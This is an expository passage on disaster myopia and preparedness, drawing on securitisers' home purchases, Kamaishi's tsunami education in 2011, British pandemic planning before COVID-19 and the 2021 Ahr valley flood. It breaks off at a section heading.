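
### What the managers did with their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used mortgage securitizers' own home purchases to separate their beliefs from their incentives at work. Someone who packages mortgages for a bank may profit from a boom she expects to end badly, but she has no such reason to buy an overpriced house with her own money.

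They sampled mid-level managers from the 2006 attendance list of the largest conference on securitisation, the business of turning loans into securities. Using public records, they traced the managers' home purchases and sales. They compared them with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing: lawyers outside real estate, and analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably received similar bonuses.

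If the managers knew that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, they increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups. The homes of managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis performed particularly badly.

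Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise "somewhat flimsy", noting that the founder of the hedge fund Magnetar bet against housing and bought a mansion anyway. His example is a good reason not to treat one purchase as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to a comparison between groups, because lawyers also like big houses. A home is also a much larger share of a mid-level manager's wealth than of a hedge-fund founder's.

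The study makes it hard to believe that most of these managers secretly knew a crash was imminent, but it cannot show how likely they thought one was. A manager who put the chance at 10% might still have bought a house. Cheng and colleagues also point out that the managers were not subprime borrowers, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought about subprime loans. Some could have offset the risk, for instance by betting against housebuilders' shares.

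Sincere belief does not rule out the influence of incentives, because people whose income depends on a boom have a reason to convince themselves that it will last. The managers may have been honestly wrong partly for this reason. The evidence therefore counts against pure cynicism as an explanation, but bad incentives may still have played a role at the banks, including among the senior executives, whom the study did not cover.

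Making banks hold more capital helps under either explanation, because it protects them whether or not their staff expect another crisis. Haldane wanted the authorities to design the stress tests, partly because they ought to be less prone to myopia than banks. But he had also said that officials were just as likely to be myopic, and that their own tests had relied too much on the Golden Decade.

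### Warnings about AI shares

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that share prices, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI, looked stretched on several measures, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. The International Monetary Fund gave a similar warning that month. US share prices still ended the year slightly higher than they were at the time of the Bank's warning.

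Investors may have believed the warnings and still kept their shares. An investor might think shares have a 20% chance of falling by 30% over the next year, and will otherwise rise by 15%. Her expected gain is 6%, which may be more than she would earn on cash, so she has a reason to keep her shares. A few good months do not show that the Bank was wrong either, because it warned of a higher risk without predicting a date. It would be stronger evidence of disaster myopia if a lender had made large loans to AI companies and never worked out what it would lose if their shares collapsed.

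## The 2011 tsunami and the Kamaishi schools

Tsunami planners in north-eastern Japan had about 400 years of records but still expected much smaller waves than those that struck on 11 March 2011. About 18,500 people died or went missing. In the port of Kamaishi, however, nearly all the schoolchildren survived, and many people credited lessons that had taught the children not to trust official predictions.

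### The warnings on 11 March

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | A magnitude 9.0 earthquake strikes off the coast |
| 14:49 | The first tsunami warning goes out, followed by forecasts of 6 m for Miyagi and 3 m for Iwate, the prefecture that includes Kamaishi |
| About 15:10 | A buoy 10 km off Kamaishi records a rapid rise in the sea |
| 15:14 | The forecasts rise to over 10 m for Miyagi and 6 m for Iwate |
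| 15:20–15:35 | Waves of 10 to 20 m reach many towns in the area |
| 15:30 | The forecast for Iwate rises to over 10 m |

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains why the first forecast was too low. To warn people within three minutes, the agency estimated the earthquake's size from fast seismic waves, which hardly get any stronger above about magnitude 8. It calculated a magnitude of 7.9, which looked right because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the area. The earthquake was actually magnitude 9.0, which releases about 45 times as much energy.

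Ando, Ishida and colleagues (2013) point out in *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* that better data existed. By 15:00 a seabed pressure gauge had detected a 5.2 m wave, which implied a height of about 30 m at the coast. The agency received the data in real time but treated the gauges as a secondary source and did not use them for a warning until 15:30.

Ando and colleagues also interviewed 150 survivors, mostly in Iwate, a sample that does not represent the whole coast. Only 31% went to higher ground as soon as the shaking stopped. Of the 103 who did something else first, 47 expected a small tsunami and 40 wanted to check on family or neighbours. Just five had not considered a tsunami. Most people who delayed therefore knew about the danger, but many underestimated its size.

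Of the 52 who explained why they had expected a small tsunami, 27 mentioned the 1960 tsunami from Chile, 22 mentioned earlier warnings, and 17 mentioned nearby breakwaters. Only four mentioned that day's warning. Many interviewees had never heard it, because the power had failed or the loudspeakers were hard to understand, so the low forecast could not have misled them. It may still have contributed to deaths elsewhere. Thirty interviewees said they would have left immediately if the first warning had predicted 10 to 15 m, though hindsight may have influenced their answers.

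### Hazard maps and sea walls

Government forecasters had divided the fault off the coast into segments and assumed that each would break almost independently. For one segment off Miyagi, they estimated a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within thirty years. Local hazard maps relied on similar scenarios and predicted waves between a third and a tenth as high as those in 2011.

An earthquake in 869 may have been as large as the one in 2011, but it happened before the 400-year record began. If such earthquakes happen on average once every 1,100 years, a 400-year record has about a 70% chance of containing none.

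Officials had used the maps to choose shelters, which put even people who evacuated at risk. In Rikuzentakata, about 70 people fled to a low-lying public building and only 11 survived. Across the whole survey, 41% of interviewees moved to a higher place after reaching their first refuge.

Sea walls also gave people false confidence. Kamaishi had finished a huge breakwater in 2008, after thirty years of work. The office responsible for it said the breakwater would reduce a tsunami like the one in 1896 to 0.6 m. On 11 March the president of an ironworks heard the 3 m forecast, relied on the breakwater, and sent his employees home, despite high ground just behind the factory. The tsunami reached 10 m in the area.

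The tsunami waves were equally high in two districts of Rikuzentakata, but they killed about 16% of the population in Takada, where buildings and breakwaters hid the sea, and 1.9% in Hirota, where people could see it from almost everywhere. Ando and colleagues found that Hirota's residents worried more about tsunamis. Those residents also lived close to hills, so the view of the sea cannot explain the whole difference.

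### How long a community remembers

Tsunamis killed about 22,000 people in the region in 1896 and about 3,000 in 1933. *Transition of Housing Location in the Damaged Coastal Areas* (Murao and Isoyama, 2012) compared what villages in Iwate did after each. Of eight districts that moved uphill after 1896 and stayed there, seven suffered far less building damage in 1933. Eleven other districts moved but had returned by 1933, partly because the new sites were far from the fishing boats and short of drinking water.

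After the 1933 tsunami, the government moved many more districts uphill. Murao and Isoyama used aerial photographs to track seven of them. One, Taro, had decided to rely on sea walls. In the other six, the number of buildings on the land damaged in 1933 rose from 120 in 1948 to 497 in 2010. Construction often increased near new sea walls, an example of the levee effect.

Researchers interviewed 100 households in December 2010 and January 2011, weeks before the tsunami. Of the 27 that had chosen to live near the coast, 19 said they had known about the risk, and 11 of those 19 had taken the sea walls into account. Some would not have moved there without the walls. Hindsight could not have affected these answers, so they are good evidence that people can know about a hazard and still settle in its path.

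Villagers also left warnings on stone markers, including one in the hamlet of Aneyoshi against building below it. The 2011 tsunami stopped short of the houses above that marker. Such stones can outlast everyone who saw the disaster, but later generations may still ignore the warnings.

Research on floods suggests that people's own memories fade much sooner. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) studied almost 1,300 settlements founded in Bohemia over several centuries. After great floods, people founded new settlements further above the rivers, but this effect faded after about a generation, when few witnesses remained. The study did not measure memory directly, and a shortage of good land could also have led people to settle near the rivers again.

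Memories of the 1960 tsunami misled some survivors of the 2011 one. They remembered the sea rising slowly, like water filling a swimming pool, and expected it to do the same again.

### What Katada taught

Toshitaka Katada of Gunma University began working with Kamaishi's schools in 2004. *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, from the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta, reports that fewer than 10% of pupils evacuated after a tsunami warning in 2006. That year Katada asked pupils what they would do if they were home alone during a big earthquake. He recalled in the Japanese magazine Wedge that most said they would call their mother or wait for their parents. He sent the answers home and asked parents whether their child would survive the next tsunami.

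Pupils drew evacuation maps of their neighbourhoods and practised drills. In mathematics, they calculated how long a tsunami would take to reach their houses. Elementary schools spent five to fifteen hours a year on the subject.

Katada taught three rules:

- Do not trust the assumed scenario. A hazard map shows one possible tsunami, and the real one may be larger.
- Do your best in the moment. Nobody knows how big the wave will be, so take the safest option available.
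- Be the first to leave. Others may follow.

In PADM terms, the first rule concerns the threat, the second concerns efficacy, and the third uses social cues to get other people moving. Katada found that some children became anxious when he told them not to trust the maps, so he taught them that running was something they could do in any tsunami.

### What the pupils did

When the earthquake struck, Kamaishi-Higashi Junior High School and the neighbouring Unosumai Elementary School were close to finishing for the day. Toriyabe (2018) reports in *東日本大震災における釜石の奇跡と悲劇* ("The Miracle and Tragedy of Kamaishi") that the junior high school's deputy head expected a tsunami and tried to order an evacuation, but a power cut had silenced the loudspeakers. Katada wrote in Wedge (2011) that the older pupils set off by themselves, saying a tsunami was coming.

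The younger children had first gone to the third floor of their school, but then followed the older pupils to the evacuation site the two schools had used in joint drills. The cliff behind the site looked as if it might collapse. Katada says a boy suggested going higher, but in the consulate's account it was a local resident. On the way they met children from a kindergarten, and some of the older pupils pushed pushchairs or led younger children. The water engulfed the first site soon after they left. The pupils used four places of refuge in all, according to the Reconstruction Agency, and about 600 from the two schools survived.

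At Kamaishi Elementary School, near the port, most pupils had already gone home, and all of them survived. One six- or seven-year-old went to the evacuation area by himself. An older boy refused to let his brother leave the house because the water outside was already too deep, and took him up to the third floor. He was applying Katada's second rule, since running would have been more dangerous.

Across the city, 2,926 elementary and junior high pupils survived and five died. One of the five had gone to help an elderly neighbour get ready to leave, as she had learned to do, and a chest of drawers crushed her in an aftershock.

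### Tsunami tendenko

Katada also taught a local saying, *tsunami tendenko*, which means that in a tsunami everyone should flee separately and at once, without waiting or searching for family. The aim is to keep one person's delay from killing a whole household.

The rule works only if family members trust one another to follow it. A parent who drives to the school to collect a child takes a great risk for no benefit if the child has already left, but may be the child's only chance of escape if she is still waiting. Katada therefore told pupils to assure their parents that they would definitely escape.

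Tendenko, the advice to flee at once without waiting for others, is harder to apply to people who cannot flee alone. Ando and colleagues estimated that at least 5% of the local population needed care or had trouble moving, and found that relatives often stayed with bedridden family members. Telling those relatives to run would save some of them, but saving the people they care for as well requires arranging help in advance.

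### Okawa and Unosumai

At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Miyagi, pupils and teachers waited in the playground for most of the 51 minutes before the water came. Some people suggested climbing the hill behind the school, according to a summary in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive. The group eventually set off towards higher ground beside the river instead, and the tsunami caught them. Of the 76 pupils and 11 staff it reached, four pupils and one teacher survived, according to an inquiry report published by Ishinomaki City. Including children who were elsewhere, the school lost 74 pupils and 10 staff.

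According to the same report, all 27 pupils who left after the earthquake, mostly with parents who had come to collect them, survived. This is awkward for *tendenko*, the advice to flee separately, which is good advice only if the people looking after the children are also fleeing.

The staff had some useful information. A loudspeaker near the playground announced a major tsunami warning and told people to keep away from the coast and riverbanks, but the inquiry found that it gave neither the expected height nor the arrival time. Parents probably told the staff about the 6 m forecast. The hazard map showed the water stopping about half a kilometre short of the school. Hayashi (2016) argues in *Okawa Elementary School Calamity in Ishinomaki City from the Disaster Prevention Education* that this distance was within the margin of error on such flat land.

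The case for climbing seems strong under the cost-loss rule. Suppose climbing was certain to kill one child, and staying would have killed all 76 if the tsunami came. Climbing would still have been the better choice if the chance of a tsunami reaching the school was above about 1.3%. With a major warning in force, the teachers could hardly have ruled out a chance that small.

The official inquiry (2014) blamed the late decision, the choice of the riverbank, the school's weak planning and the way officials had presented the hazard map. In 2016, a district court ruled that staff could have foreseen the tsunami once they heard city vehicles urging people to leave, The Japan Times (2016) reported. They heard this warning about seven minutes before the water arrived. A higher court later also found negligence in the preparations before the disaster, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan*. The Supreme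 Court upheld the award of about 1.44 billion yen to the families of 23 children, according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Compensation finalized for families of pupils killed in tsunami*.

In Unosumai, the district of the two Kamaishi schools, just over 200 people took shelter in a two-storey disaster prevention centre, and more than 160 of them died. The building was not a designated tsunami refuge, but residents had gathered there in a drill eight days earlier. These people believed they were in danger and acted on it, so disbelief cannot explain their deaths. They had learned from the drill and the building's name to go to the wrong place.

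### Did the lessons save the children?

Katada and Kanai (2016), in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, credit the lessons with making the evacuation possible. The famous survival rate of 99.8% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it covers every elementary and junior high pupil in the city, including those who were never near the water. More than 1,000 of Kamaishi's roughly 40,000 people died, so the survival rate for the whole city was also above 97%.

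Children did comparatively well elsewhere too. In the six cities Ando and colleagues studied, children under 15 made up about 12% of residents in the flooded areas but only about 5% of the dead. The tsunami came on a weekday afternoon, when many were at school with adults to lead them, and the Okawa inquiry found no other school with losses as heavy as Okawa's. Still, the five Kamaishi pupils who died made up only about 0.5% of the city's deaths. That figure excludes children too young for school, but it is far enough below 5% to suggest that Kamaishi did better than most.

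The change since 2006 is also hard to interpret. Few pupils evacuated that year, but in 2011 almost everyone in the region felt the strongest shaking of their lives. All 14 of the city's elementary and junior high schools used the lessons, so there was no untaught group to compare their pupils with.

Terrain also affected survival. *What Differentiated Local Casualties Caused by the Tsunami?* compared villages in Kamaishi and three other municipalities and found that death rates varied widely even where building damage was similar. A village's location was part of the reason. The two Unosumai schools had hills within reach, and the pupils were lucky that the cliff alarmed someone before the water arrived. Their teachers had also expected a tsunami, whereas Okawa's staff hesitated.

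The best evidence that the lessons worked comes from Kamaishi Elementary School, where most pupils had no teacher to lead them and some had no adult at all. The lessons probably helped, particularly by making children leave early and keep going after they reached the official evacuation site, but nobody knows how many would have died without them.

Newspapers called the children's survival the "Miracle of Kamaishi". JAMCO's *The "Miracle" of Kamaishi* (2011), a documentary synopsis, reports that pupils and staff thought the word made their survival sound accidental. In the Government of Japan's *LESSONS FROM DISASTERS*, Katada says the children prefer to call their survival an achievement. He was reluctant to use "miracle" because five children had died, but came to accept it as a way to keep the story from being forgotten. The word also draws attention away from the adults who died in the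 same district.

### Warnings since 2024

Japan changed its warnings after 2011. When a very large earthquake makes the first estimate unreliable, the Meteorological Agency now assumes the largest magnitude it considers possible and calls the expected tsunami "huge" instead of giving a height. After an earthquake in 2016, an official said the new advice was "to head to the highest possible ground", according to South China Morning Post's *Lessons from Japan's 2011 tsunami help save lives in latest earthquake*.

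On 1 January 2024, an earthquake on the Noto peninsula led to Japan's first major tsunami warning since 2011. A presenter on NHK, the public broadcaster, shouted at viewers to flee and reminded them of the 2011 disaster. In some places the water arrived within minutes, so people who waited for official details had almost no time left to escape.

Other warnings were about earthquakes that might follow an earlier one. In August 2024 the government issued its first advisory that a huge earthquake was more likely than usual along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast. The chance of one within a week was roughly one in several hundred. The government asked people to continue their normal lives and check their preparations, but some resorts closed their beaches and travellers cancelled bookings. No huge earthquake came, and the government lifted the advisory after a week. In December 2025,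 after an earthquake off Aomori, a similar advisory covered the northern coast, including Kamaishi, and again no huge earthquake followed that week.

After an earthquake off Kamchatka, Russia, in July 2025, authorities in Japan told nearly two million people to evacuate. Many went to hills and rooftops, and one woman died when her car fell from a cliff as she drove to safety. The highest waves in Japan were a little over one metre. Not everyone told to leave necessarily did, and those who left may be slower to go next time. In the four years before the 2011 disaster, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued 15 tsunami warnings or alerts, and many of the waves that followed were small or negligible.

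## Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19

Japan's planners had expected tsunamis much smaller than the one in 2011. British planners prepared for a pandemic that could kill more people than COVID-19 did, but they mistakenly expected it to be influenza and assumed that nobody could stop it spreading. There is good evidence of what they knew, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which held hearings until March 2026, could compel governments to hand over documents. *Module 1 report*, by the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), examined the years before the pandemic.

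### What governments knew

On 18 September 2019, about three months before doctors detected a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* called on leaders to take seven urgent actions. The board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had convened, warned of "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, Global Citizen reports. COVID-19 has killed about 22 million people, according to the estimate Hallett uses.

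The board had also reviewed the advice that governments received after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak. Governments had carried out many of the recommendations poorly or not at all. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019) quotes the board's description of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments act during a scare and then forget.

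The WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events from 2011 to 2018, about one every two days. None became a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, so someone who expected a new outbreak to fade was nearly always right.

The British government had not let its estimate of the danger fall to zero, as disaster myopia would predict. In 2018 officials told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk, with a 3% chance each year and up to 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case". They based the 3% on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, which killed roughly 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK, or about 90,000 on average. The expected toll was therefore:

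0.03 × 90,000 = 2,700 deaths a year

If preparation could have prevented a fifth of those deaths, it would have saved an average of 540 lives a year, nearly a third of the number killed on British roads in 2019. Most of the deaths occurred in the 1918 pandemic, when medicine could do much less. Even so, officials had enough information in 2018 to justify serious spending.

### Two exercises

Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's pandemic plans over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 participants. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals and social care, for example, had no way to expand quickly enough.

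The exercise started in week seven, so it skipped the period when containment might have worked. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) confirms that the exercise was not intended to find ways to prevent widespread transmission.

Exercise Cygnus led to a draft emergency bill, which gave the government a starting point for its coronavirus law. In February 2017, ministers also asked for work on more radical ways to control transmission and agreed to consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home. Officials set up a board to follow up the exercise but left both ideas out of its work plan. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit.

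The Department of Health and Social Care later stated that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Hallett found that 14 of the 22 were incomplete in June 2020. Both statements could be true, because actions can be taken forward without being finished.

The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020. An unnamed former government source, quoted in PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, explained that "frankly it would terrify people". One anonymous remark cannot establish the motive, but it reflects the common fear that the public will panic. Secrecy also kept councils from learning until 2022 about another exercise, which had discussed quarantine. The head of their national association told the inquiry that knowing about such issues would have changed local planning.

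The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, used a scenario closer to what happened, in which a new influenza virus, H7N9, began in China and reached the United States with air travellers. It was a series of events that started in January 2019 and ended with a four-day exercise in August for federal, state and local officials, companies and other organisations (City of Chicago, 2019). *Crimson Contagion*, an online summary, reports that 110 million Americans fell ill in the simulation, 7.7 million went to hospital and 586,000 died. It also reports that the federal government lacked the money to respond and that participants were unsure which agency did what.

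HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. However, the administration had much less time to act than the British government. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

### Planning to cope with the deaths

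Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that influenza would make half the population ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people living in the UK in 2020, that meant:

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The UK's strategy assumed that a pandemic's spread almost certainly could not be stopped. Hallett concludes that people who called the UK well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them.

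UK planners had a second scenario for new diseases other than influenza, modelled on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. In the 2019 risk assessment, this scenario involved 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for influenza. Planners assumed that basic contact tracing would control a SARS-like outbreak and that nothing would stop an influenza pandemic, so nobody prepared to trace contacts on a large scale. COVID-19 fell between the two scenarios, with about 225,000 deaths in the UK by June 2023.

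In the terms of the Protective Action Decision Model, the government had threat belief but did not believe it could do much to stop the spread. Hallett's first report does not quote officials reasoning that a pandemic "can't happen here". The closest statement is in the government's 2018 biosecurity strategy, which claimed "world-leading capabilities" for dealing with disease outbreaks. Some witnesses later called the pandemic a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS, another deadly coronavirus disease, had already shown the danger.

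The planners had some good arguments. Influenza was and still is the largest predictable pandemic risk. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only "half" agreed that planners had neglected prevention, and thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessment, said the unit lacked the capacity to develop many scenarios. Hallett accepts that nobody could expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, but argues that it could have built testing, tracing and isolation systems that would work against many diseases.

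### Who questioned the plan?

Advisers mostly answered the questions the health department asked them. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee for new respiratory viruses, said this work filled the committee's agendas and left no time to consider the unexpected. The chair of the vaccination committee said that, as far as he knew, the department had never asked his committee to plan for any pandemic except influenza.

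Some people did object, including Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, who asked for more attention to prevention in 2013 and twice in 2014. He told the inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". His experience suggests that the government needed both advisers willing to raise such objections and a requirement that ministers and officials answer them.

Many witnesses blamed "groupthink", the tendency of people in a group to think alike, though two rejected this explanation. Hallett points out that the word alone only describes an outcome. The term "normalcy bias" often has the same problem. The narrow questions and crowded agendas are better evidence because they explain how a mistaken assumption could survive for nine years even if nobody in the group was unusually complacent.

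Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covers the government's decisions after the virus appeared. She judged the response "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a "lost month". On 2 March, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chaired the government's emergency committee on the virus for the first time. Italy imposed nationwide restrictions a week later, and Johnson ordered people in the UK to stay at home on 23 March.

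Delaying the lockdown mattered because infections were growing exponentially. If they double every three and a half days, waiting a week makes the outbreak four times as large. Many people had started avoiding others before 23 March, so infections probably grew more slowly than this in the final week. The report cites modelling that suggests locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and decision-makers at the time had poor data on how far the virus had spread. They also had to devise a policy during the emergency because the 2011 strategy contained no plan for a lockdown.

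### The countries that ranked best

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and the UK second. The table compares some of the rankings with official COVID-19 death counts from before vaccines could make much difference.

| Country | Index rank, 2019 | Deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
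|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | about 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | about 1,100 |
| Australia | 4 | about 35 |
| South Korea | 9 | about 18 |
| New Zealand | 35 | about 5 |
| Taiwan | not ranked | 0.3 |

The 2019 Global Health Security Index mostly measured whether a country had things such as laboratories, laws and plans. It could not measure how soon leaders would use them or whether the plans suited the virus that came. Britain ranked first for rapid response, although its pandemic strategy did not aim to stop transmission. A high rank also meant only that a country scored better than others. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the index's publishers warned that no country was fully prepared.

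In The Lancet, COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness index scores and either infection rates or death rates among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found a more favourable result in BMJ Global Health. They used excess deaths, adjusted for age, because poorer countries fail to record many COVID-19 deaths and tend to have younger populations. On that measure, countries with higher scores did better on average, though the United States remained an exception. Some of these researchers worked for the organisation behind the index, but the adjustment is sensible. The index may therefore have some value for comparing countries in general but be a poor guide to those with the highest scores.

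### SARS and MERS in East Asia

In May 2015, a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards, the country added isolation beds and built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. South Korea was detecting COVID-19 cases in January 2020. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, also expanded COVID-19 testing quickly, quarantined people who might have been infected and restricted international travel early.

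Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS, but it studied the disease. An exercise in June 2003 drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment and care homes. A 2005 report by the Health Protection Agency found that tracing and quarantine had controlled SARS even without a vaccine or a rapid test. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 cases. Participants asked how South Korea had handled the disease, and one of the 12 resulting actions was to write a briefing paper on its response. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the paper.

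The comparison supports the idea that direct experience leads governments to act on knowledge that others have but don't use. But Canada doesn't fit easily. SARS killed 44 people there, mostly in and around Toronto, yet by the end of 2020 Canada had about 400 COVID-19 deaths per million. New Zealand did far better without having had a SARS epidemic. Experience seems to have helped where governments responded to it by building laboratories, passing laws and hiring staff.

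East Asia and western Europe differed in other ways. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, which makes it easier to control arrivals. South Korean law allowed investigators to use phone and bank-card records to trace contacts, which many Europeans might have resisted. Travellers had also brought the virus into Europe many times before most governments there were testing widely. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say how much of the gap came from remembering SARS or MERS.

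### The mild pandemic of 2009

Western Europe's most recent pandemic, the H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") of 2009, had given people reason to worry less about the next one. In July 2009, British officials gave a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but the official count was eventually 457. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear over the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. A BMJ investigation reported that some of the WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies. The criticism about conflicts of interest holds regardless of the death toll, but the criticism of the spending is weaker because governments had to order vaccine before they knew how dangerous the virus was. It could have been reasonable for France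 to order more doses than it ended up needing, although 94 million may still have been too many.

Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response, called it "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. In Dillon's terms, she treated 2009 as a vulnerable near miss, while others seem to have treated it as a resilient one. Participants in Cygnus relied on memories of 2009 instead of the written plans, and Hallett concludes that the mild pandemic had given governments a false sense of security. Fear of another embarrassing overreaction could also have slowed decisions in 2020, but that is harder to prove.

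### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect preparation even if they judge the danger correctly. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in US presidential elections with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage.

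Suppose a government can spend $100 million on flood defences now or $500 million on relief after a flood. The defences would prevent an estimated $1.5 billion of damage. But the residents they protect may never notice, while relief arrives when the public is paying attention, so a president who wants to win the next election has a reason to wait.

The study covers storms, floods and similar disasters, so applying it to pandemics takes some guesswork. Popular presidents, or places that recover well, may also differ in ways the data do not capture. The $15 is an average for the small amounts the government was spending, and the return would probably fall if it spent much more. The result is still compatible with a psychological explanation, since politicians are responding to an incentive that exists partly because voters overlook disasters that never happen.

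Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union fit this account. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff for an event with a set date and an obvious person to blame if it went badly, but between 2009 and January 2020 it committed only about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as a new disease appeared. Putting an imminent problem first can be reasonable, but the board on pandemic influenza was already behind schedule when preparations for leaving the EU began.

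### Spending since COVID-19

The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement, though they still had to negotiate how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the benefits of research on them.

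By contrast, the US health department began in August 2025 to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that other types of vaccine were safer and more broadly effective. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

A senior official admitted to the inquiry that Britain's 2022 resilience plan came with no new money. In June 2025 the government announced £1 billion for laboratories that study animal diseases, a likely source of the next pandemic. That autumn it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. Hallett had recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, so the next is due by 2028.

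## The Ahr valley flood of 2021

Officials in the Ahr valley in western Germany had far less time than British pandemic planners, who had years to correct their plans. They had one afternoon and evening in July 2021 to realise that a small river was about to rise far above any level its gauges had recorded. Forecasters predicted a record flood about five hours before the water was halfway up houses in the village of Altenahr, but the district told people to leave only after those houses had flooded. Across the valley, 134 people died.

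### 14 July, hour by hour

The gauge at Altenahr normally reads about 0.75 m. Before 2021 its highest reading since 1946 was 3.71 m, in June 2016. The state environment office, which forecasts floods in Rhineland-Palatinate, reviewed its own work in *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann et al., 2022). The table combines times from that report with times from *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck et al., 2023).

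| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July, morning | Forecast peak at Altenahr: 2.25 m |
| 11:17 | Red warning: a flood worse than a 20-year flood within 24 hours |
| 15:26 | Forecast peak: 5.19 m |
| 17:17 | Purple warning, the highest level |
| 18:25 | Forecast peak cut to 4.06 m |
| 19:35 | A phone app warns of more than 5 m |
| 20:30 | Houses in Altenahr are reportedly half under water |
| 20:43 | Forecast peak: 6.92 m |
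| 20:45 | The gauge fails at 5.75 m |
| 23:09 | The district declares an emergency and tells people within 50 m of the river to leave |
| 15 July, about 02:00 | The river peaks at about 10 m, judging by marks it left |

Forecasters had been predicting the storm since 11 July, and a European warning system issued a flash-flood notice for the Ahr on 13 July. But forecasters could not tell which valley would get the most rain. One forecast on 13 July put the heaviest rain over a different river, the Nahe, and another that night put it west of the state. At 2 p.m. on 14 July, the office ran its river model with 20 equally likely weather forecasts, and the predicted peaks at Altenahr differed by more than 3.5 m.

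At 18:25 the office cut its forecast peak to 4.06 m, after a new weather forecast predicted less rain over the Ahr. The river was already rising by 44 cm an hour. The new figure was still higher than the record, but anyone who had seen the forecast of 5.19 m three hours earlier could have concluded that the danger was passing. The office's website showed the forecast as a single dotted line, without the range of possible peaks.

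Nobody forecast a water level of 10 m. Berkler and colleagues argue that nobody could have, because debris blocked the bridges and held back water, which then surged downstream when the bridges broke. They estimate that this added 2 to 3 m to the water level at Altenahr. But the office's 22:24 forecast of 7.07 m was already nearly twice the record.

Many people never saw these figures. The office sent its red and purple warnings through the KATWARN app, to which only about 18% of the district's residents subscribed. It also sent automatic e-mails with gauge forecasts to the district administration. A programming error blocked separate e-mails that should have gone to districts with each app warning. The office, assessing its own performance, considers this failure unimportant because its other channels worked.

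### Why the flood seemed impossible

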